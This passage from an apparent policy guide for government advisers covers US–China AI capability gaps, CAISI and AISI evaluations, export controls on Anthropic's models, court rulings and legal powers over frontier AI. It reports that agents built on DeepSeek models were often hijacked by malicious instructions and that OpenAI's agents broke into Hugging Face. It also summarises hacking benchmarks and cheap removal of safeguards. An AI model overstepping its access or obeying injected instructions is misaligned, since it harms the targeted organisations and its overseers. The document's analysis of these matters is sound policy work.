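Another method divides the difference in scores by the speed at which the best models improve. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model on the index was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, which was 6.1 points ahead. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap was:

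6.1 ÷ 14 × 12 = 5.2 months

The two methods nearly agree in this case, but they can differ widely. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months when Epoch AI matched release dates. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Matching release dates shows when the leaders passed the followers' present level. Dividing the score gap by the yearly trend roughly estimates how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level, which is what someone defending a hospital network wants to know. This second figure is larger just after the leaders make a jump.

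The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one matches an American model that is five months old. The gap is five months on release day and nine months just before the next release, although neither country has sped up or slowed down. Someone who measures only on release days will report a gap of five months, even though the average over the year is seven.

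### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has its own index, which uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results with this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and gave it 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has a 50% chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

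The evaluation covered nine tests in five fields and weighted each field equally. These six results show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
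| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No, but a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32%, estimated from a sample | 71% |

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. An adviser who trusted the report would have understated the gap by six months. Memorised answers may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking exercises, which are public. DeepSeek had also left out the tests on which its model was weakest.

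Other Chinese companies' scores need the same care. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. American companies also choose flattering tests, so advisers in Beijing should be equally careful with their scores.

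CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The gap appears to have narrowed from DeepSeek's eight-month lag, though part of the improvement may come from a change of tests. The results CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 covered four fields and did not include the abstract puzzles that had counted against DeepSeek.

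CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, whereas the best models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on this test alone, which they said made the score less certain.

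CAISI's independence is open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's best defence is that it chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results. Anyone with enough chips can also download the model and repeat the public tests.

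Some critics complain that the results arrive too late. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government was slow to release the results. Publication has become faster. The GLM-5.2 assessment came a month after the model, and the Kimi K3 assessment came a week after, before Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

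### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ because analysts use different tests, as well as different dates and formulas. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that found Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese companies may be tailoring their models to the public tests, perhaps unintentionally.

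Estimates of how far a developer trails the frontier also depend on the subject tested. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on 70 short exercises, but only a seven-month-old model on a long attack against a simulated company. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

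Most estimates of the American lead over China in AI are based on public release dates, so they leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because there is evidence that Chinese companies rush to release their models, while American companies often hold theirs for months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. The percentage can be small even when one side is many months behind, if the tests are easy enough for both sides to score above 90%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65.

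| Published in 2026 | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, all subjects | 4 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| June | Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| July | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
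| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| October | Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models | 3–6 months |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and American models, after new curbs on chips and copying | Up to 9 months |
| December | ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones | About 9 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because hardly any two measure the same thing. To tell a minister whether the gap is growing, an adviser has to follow one source over time. Epoch AI, for example, finds an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. AISI's gap for hacking narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025.

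### What would happen if the United States slowed down

A President who is considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese AI capabilities would be if American companies slowed, rather than how large it is now (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*). That depends on how much of China's capability is home-grown and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation.

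ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give the American developers a lead of 13 months. Distillation is thought to shorten that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes. The evidence on distillation is thin. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger one.

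ChinaTalk concludes that American companies could hold back new models for longer without losing much of their lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. This is true only while the copying continues. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If those defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, so a delay will lose more of the lead. An adviser therefore can't consistently promise the President both a longer lead from stopping distillation and a pause that barely reduces it.

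### "Red Lines" and absolute capability

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that officials should ask what Chinese systems can do, rather than how far behind they are. A system that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American system is better. Remler thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

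In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. An attacker using it could therefore still harm a small company with weak defences, even though American models perform better.

*Red Lines* sorts the dangers into three areas: military power and hacking; censorship, surveillance and espionage; and industrial dominance. They can arise when the Chinese Communist Party uses a system itself or when people elsewhere adopt it. The report cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That result doesn't apply to every Chinese model, since none of the public attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2.

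Remler is right about defence, where the government needs to know what an attacker can do now. But the gap is still useful for timing. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download abilities that only closed models have today. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, after defenders had had about five months to prepare, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

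Remler also wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release. That is probably too little time for a full evaluation, since even the week-old Kimi K3 results were preliminary. A short notice on hacking within three days, followed by a full report a few weeks later, would be more realistic.

### The House report on open-weight models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation in which they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. They found that American companies already use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Much of this use is hard to trace because a company can adapt and rename a model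 before building it into another product.

The committees compare this with the case of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars. They add that the attacker behind a series of South Korean bank breaches reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

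The report makes a stronger case on hacking than on dependence. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights. Dependence is mostly a risk with later versions. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That is possible, but an adviser should ask which cases the committees found, because a clean test result can't refute the claim.

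### Whether China is running the same race

The House report and most measurements of the gap assume that China wants what the United States wants. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues instead that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race toward other goals. Beijing's 2025 AI Plus initiative, for instance, aims to spread AI through the government and the economy. During the 2026 Spring Festival, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies promoted their chatbots so heavily that Tencent's passed 50 million daily users.

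Measuring the gap between developers in months leaves out price. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro's price advantage depends on the comparison, though. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

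Qian doubts that success in other areas will help China catch up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. This is a fair point about who will build the most capable model, but a country could still gain a great deal economically or militarily by adopting slightly older models everywhere.

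Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for assuming that a rival shares their own side's aims. Analysts can guard against it by writing down what the rival would do under each possible aim. A company that wants above all to build the most capable model would keep scaling up its training runs and might keep the results secret. One that wants users would cut prices and give its models away. Moonshot has done some of both. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and the company planned to publish the weights. An adviser should tell the President that this evidence fits either aim, and say what further evidence would settle the question.

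### Treating the unknown as absent

CAISI can download only what Chinese companies release. If Beijing restricted access to the best models, the measured gap would widen even if Chinese progress had not slowed. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. Before presenting such a delay as proof that export controls work, an adviser should find out whether the company is withholding a finished model.

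Military use is even harder to assess. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and Remler argues that no company can refuse the party. *Red Lines* concedes, however, that practical obstacles slow military adoption. Public tests don't show which models the army uses, or for what. The House report has an annex on Z.ai and the army's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified, so officials with clearance can learn more than the public. A briefing should list military use as unknown and identify who has looked for evidence, because if it omits the subject, the minister may assume there is nothing to find.

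### When the foreign developers are American

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The most important foreign developers for Britain, the EU, India and most other countries are American. These countries' governments need to know whether access will continue and how early they will hear about dangerous new abilities. The gap between American and Chinese models matters to them for different reasons.

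| Who is asking | What a six-month gap means to them |
|---|---|
| An American official considering a slowdown | The lead that American companies could lose |
| A British official who protects hospitals from hackers | Roughly how long the hospitals have before attackers can download today's best abilities |
| An Indian ministry that has lost access to American models | How much progress it gives up by switching to a Chinese open-weight model |

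The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives Britain early warning by testing some American models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. If hospitals need eight months to repair their systems and attackers can download a comparable model five months after release, repairs that start on release day will finish three months too late. To finish in time, hospitals would need a warning from AISI three months before release, or they would have to make the repairs faster.

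**The EU** can require companies that sell there to answer its questions, which helps with early warning but not with keeping access to foreign models. For that, its advisers need the same survey as a state with little compute, showing which public services depend on foreign models. They should also check whether a European model could replace the ones those services use.

**India** has a large market to offer but no frontier developer, and American companies have no duty to brief its government before a release. Its advisers could ask for advance notice of releases when the government signs large contracts, or arrange to receive AISI's findings. They should also watch for signs that access is at risk, such as draft American export rules or new contract terms for foreign customers. Chinese open-weight models are a useful fallback if the government downloads and tests them before it needs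 them. Beijing could restrict later versions, as Washington restricted Fable 5.

US allies may find it easier to learn about Chinese developers than about American ones. *Red Lines* recommends that the State Department and a core group of allies meet monthly to share information on China's AI industry. These meetings probably wouldn't cover what OpenAI or Anthropic hasn't released yet, and a government that spies on an ally's companies could lose more goodwill than the information is worth. Most US allies will have to get this information through contracts, testing agreements and the law.

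## Listing the laws and powers already available

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a 2018 law on exports to stop two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours of receiving the department's letter. Ten days earlier, the President had issued Executive Order 14409, which left government testing of new models voluntary. An adviser who had listed only laws about AI would have told the White House that it had no quick way to stop a released model.

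A briefing has to cover existing powers because they determine which options the government can use. In the release example given earlier, a test was worth 4.84 because the minister could delay any model it flagged. If the minister can only ask for a delay, and the company agrees half the time, the same test is worth 2.42. An adviser who doesn't know which case applies can't say whether the test is worth running.

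### Building the list

For each power, the adviser records its legal source, who holds it, what triggers it, how fast it works, what it doesn't cover and how likely it is to survive a court challenge.

The source should be a numbered section of the current law, read in the original. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, so older summaries may be out of date. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, on the power to demand information, is part of an online edition that marks the changes.

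The holder of a power is whoever can sign the order to use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter, and a senior official later told Congress that no other department had needed to review it, according to S&P Global (2026). If an independent regulator holds the power, a minister can ask the regulator to use it but can't promise that it will.

The trigger is what officials must establish before they act, so it determines what evidence the adviser should collect. Speed is the time between the minister's decision and when someone outside government has to change what they do.

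The last entry needs to cover both whether a judge would suspend the order within days and whether the government would eventually win. The first question matters far more if the order only has to last three weeks.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), is a good starting point for the United States. LawAI considered the Defense Production Act and the export rules especially promising, but thought that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The table includes only existing law.

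| Power and source | Holder | Trigger | Speed | What it can't reach | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | Commerce Department | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or a new technology essential to security | Hours | Use by Americans at home; copies already abroad | Good for weights, doubtful for remote access |
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | President, through departments | A national defence need | Days to weeks | Needs unrelated to defence; most powers lapse unless Congress renews them | Untested against a model's safeguards |
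| US emergency powers (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | President | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Hours, once officials can name a target | Dealings with no foreign interest | Strong against foreign thieves, weak against American firms |
| US consumer protection (FTC Act, 1914) | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practices | Weeks for documents, often years for penalties | Security threats that don't injure consumers | Strong for subpoenas, unclear for rogue agents |
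| US procurement (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018) | Heads of agencies | A significant supply chain risk | Days to order, months to carry out | Sales to anyone else | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| US hacking and trade-secret law | FBI and Justice Department | Evidence of a crime | Hours for a warrant | Suspects in countries that won't help | Strong against thieves |
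| US state laws (SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027) | State officials | A release or a defined incident | 24 hours to 15 days for reports | They can't stop a model | Little tested; Congress could override them |
| EU information requests and evaluations (AI Act, Articles 91–92) | European Commission | A compliance check or a suspected systemic risk | Weeks | Models with no link to the EU market | Probably good, but the scope is disputed |
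| EU restrictions and recalls (AI Act, Article 93) | European Commission | A breach or a serious systemic risk | Days if urgent, otherwise months | Copies that thieves hold | Untested |
| UK investment screening (National Security and Investment Act, 2021) | Ministers | A purchase that may threaten security | Days for an interim order | Thefts and product releases | Good |
| UK emergency regulations (Civil Contingencies Act, 2004) | Ministers | Threat of serious damage in the UK | Hours, but Parliament must approve within seven days | Companies and computers abroad | Untested on AI |
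| UK hacking and espionage law (Computer Misuse Act, 1990; National Security Act, 2023) | Police | Evidence of a crime | Hours for a warrant | Suspects in countries that won't help | Strong against thieves |

AISI isn't in the table because it tests models by agreement. Britain also has reporting duties for security breaches, but they fit AI developers poorly. The ICO's *Report a NIS incident* explains that one set of rules covers the systems behind certain digital services and another covers personal data. A developer that loses only its model weights may not have to report under either.

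### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter was far broader, covering every foreign national anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so Americans lost access too.

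David Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, but Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal theory at least plausible. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, but customers never receive them.

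Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds cited in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds have problems. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review points out that the military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

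No court ruled on the controls. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, and four days later he withdrew all the controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that a customer that had sued then dropped its case. An adviser could reasonably tell a minister that another such letter would probably work for a few weeks, but that the government might well lose if a challenge went to trial.

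The letter may also have made other companies more cooperative. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and that OpenAI did so. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for agreeing. Still, asking a company to cooperate belongs on the list of the minister's options, with a note on what the company thinks would happen if it refused.

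### Two courts on the supply-chain designation

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later counted this contradiction against the government.

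Hegseth made the designation under two laws with similar wording. The older one, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. (The definitions are so alike that a LawAI article on the case at one point prints the second as if it were the first.)

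On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the section 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic had openly enforced a contract term, which isn't what an adversary does. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging.

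On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority considered training a model to refuse certain tasks to be a way of "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The difference in wording explains only part of the split, because the judges also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted, attributing its decision to the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's opinions.

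Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. LawAI argues that Anthropic should win, because Congress was worried about hidden back doors in products such as Kaspersky's antivirus software, and "manipulate" first appeared in a bill about "a malicious actor". This history helps Anthropic less than LawAI suggests, since Congress replaced "a malicious actor" with "any person" before it passed the law. On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

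Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the California court granted a permanent injunction, but defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of covered work. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government only had to win once. The entry in the adviser's list therefore has to name the statute, because listing the supply chain designation only as "struck down" or "upheld" would be wrong.

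The designation would also be a poor tool against a dangerous model. It took Claude out of Pentagon systems over 180 days and left Anthropic free to sell to everyone else. If a minister wants to use a power like this, the adviser can help most by putting the evidence in writing before anyone announces the decision.

### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, along with some marketing material, and reportedly plans to question senior executives.

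The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said by 1 October whether it had found any violation. Courts usually enforce a relevant subpoena, so the FTC can rely on its power to get documents. Winning a case would be harder. If a company told customers that it monitored its models and it didn't, that would be ordinary deception. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and it is unclear whether that counts as an unfair practice towards consumers.

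The adviser should list the FTC's power to investigate separately from its power to punish, and note who may read the results of an investigation. The law limits what the FTC can disclose from subpoenaed files, so an adviser elsewhere in government can't assume the FTC will share them.

### What the EU can order

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

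*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, each stronger than the last. The Commission can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum for a first violation.

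The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond what AISI or CAISI can insist on. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its officials can ask for a model's weights and for any access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have broken the Act. If a model is dangerous but its developer has followed the rules, the Commission has to use the slower route.

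The Commission used the first power in late August. According to Mondaq, it sent one set of questions about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Using the other powers will require staff. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small and cites a recommendation that it and related teams grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

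It is also unclear which models the Act covers. It applies to models on the EU market, but a company's most dangerous model may be one it has never sold. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. No court has ruled on this interpretation.

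### Bills and pledges

Proposals and promises go on a separate list, because a minister can't enforce them and, when busy, may not notice the difference between "the law requires" and "the bill would require". The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce control remote use of American technology. The bill is an argument against the June letter, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had. A New Jersey bill would let the attorney general seek penalties when a developer's AI engages in criminal conduct. Britain has long planned an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a version that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding.

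The September accord on audits and board oversight, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a pledge. It creates no legal duty, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It may still acquire some legal force, because the FTC could call it deception if a company advertises that it keeps the pledge and then breaks it.

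### A model stolen on a Friday

Suppose that at 4 p.m. on Friday 11 December 2026, an American developer tells the government that someone has stolen a model it uses internally and has never sold. The developer's tests suggest that the model can break into ordinary company networks. On Wednesday night, someone copied the weights to a rented server abroad. If the weights fill a terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken a little over two hours, so the thief would have finished long before anyone noticed.

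American AI law didn't require the company to call. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft isn't yet an incident under California's SB 53, and the law's 24-hour warning requirement doesn't apply either. New York's law isn't yet in force.

By Saturday afternoon, the FBI can be investigating under ordinary hacking and trade-secret law. It can seek warrants and ask American hosting companies to preserve their records. It can also send urgent requests abroad through a network set up by the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, though neither China nor Russia belongs to the convention. Commerce can write to cloud companies that might hold the copy and tell them they need a licence to send it to anyone abroad. This is a stronger use of export law than the June letter, because the weights themselves are moving. But officials shouldn't simply reuse the June wording, because it would lock out the developer's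 foreign engineers, some of whom may be needed to trace the theft.

British police can act if the copy passed through a British server. British ministers can't make the company describe what the model does, although AISI can ask. Warning hospitals, banks and power companies on both sides of the Atlantic may be the most useful step on Saturday and require no legal power.

If the company has signed the EU's code of practice, it has five days to report a theft of model weights to the European Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows how weak that duty is. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The Commission added cybersecurity breaches, but only in guidelines, which don't bind the courts. The company could also argue that the Act doesn't cover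 a model it never sold.

If American intelligence agencies can name the thief by then, the President can freeze the thief's assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. The President may not need to declare a new emergency to do this, because the one over foreign hacking, first declared in 2015, has been repeatedly renewed. The government could also try using the Defense Production Act to order the developer to run its own copy of the model for defenders of critical networks before serving other customers. Lawyers should first check that the relevant parts of the Act are in force.

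Within a month, officials can start to establish who was at fault. The FTC can demand documents to see whether the company misled customers about its security. California's attorney general can ask whether the company followed its published safety framework. The Commission can begin an evaluation if it is satisfied the Act applies. These steps could make another theft less likely, but the thief may have made a hundred copies by January.

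### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough can point out that every compulsory step on Saturday, the first day, came from a law that wasn't written for AI. Such laws have no compute threshold to go out of date, and judges already know most of them. Another LawAI paper defends a related view, that governments should rely mainly on making developers pay for harm after it happens, because legislators can then act without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

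The theft exposes two weaknesses in this argument. Police and officials could act only because the company chose to call them, and the developer might not be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped to draft liability bills for New York and Rhode Island, would hold a developer responsible for harm that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or negligently caused. A thief who attacks a hospital intends the harm, so under that rule the developer could avoid liability unless someone proved that it had been careless with the weights.

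Americans for Responsible Innovation argues the opposite, that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is nearly true in California, where a company can write itself a weak safety framework. But the claim is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk. In the scenario, a similar American rule would have helped in the months before the theft if inspectors had checked compliance, but not on Friday night. A determined foreign state might still have got in.

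New laws can also fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely legal challenges to American limits on AI development under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. A clear statute would fix the June letter's main weakness, its doubtful legal authority, but the government could still be accused of restricting speech. A duty to tell officials privately about a theft looks much safer from that challenge than a ban on publishing research.

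Existing law seems adequate for pursuing someone who steals model weights, but not for finding out about the theft or preventing it. LawAI's proposed changes to SB 53 would partly address this by requiring developers to report a theft of unreleased weights whether or not anyone had been hurt, and by letting the state compel records and testimony. An adviser telling a minister about a gap should say something as specific as "California doesn't require a company to report stolen weights until somebody is hurt," rather than "AI is unregulated," so that legislators know what to amend.

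## Writing the briefing

A minister with ten minutes before a meeting may read only the first page of a briefing. The adviser should therefore put the answer ahead of the evidence, which is the reverse of how most researchers write. A good order is:

1. **The decision and its deadline.** The first skill in the UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* is understanding what decision the reader has to make.
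2. **Key judgements.** These are the conclusions that the choice depends on, each with its probability and the adviser's confidence in it. If there are several, a single main message should come first.
3. **The evidence for each judgement.** A reader who doubts one judgement can then check it without reading about the others.
4. **What is unknown**, and who has tried to find out.
5. **Options and their consequences**, including doing nothing.
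6. **Signs that would change the advice.** "We will monitor the situation" doesn't count, because nobody could say later whether the sign had appeared.
7. **A date for review.**

Much of this follows *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence agencies. The directive also requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from their last one on the subject. It forbids them to shape a judgement to suit a policy, so a policy adviser who adds options and a recommendation should keep those separate from the judgements.

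Evidence sections often make the mistake of mixing facts with guesses. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer can say that a runway is 10,000 feet long, that the airfield is almost certainly military, and that its owners will probably extend it. The photograph shows the runway's length and supports the judgement that the airfield is military, but gives almost no evidence about whether the runway will be extended. A briefing on AI might likewise report that a model broke into a simulated network in seven of ten attempts, that it could break into a real hospital's network, and that criminals will use it to do so this year. If the briefing states all three with the same confidence, the minister can't tell which one was measured.

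### Kent's "serious possibility"

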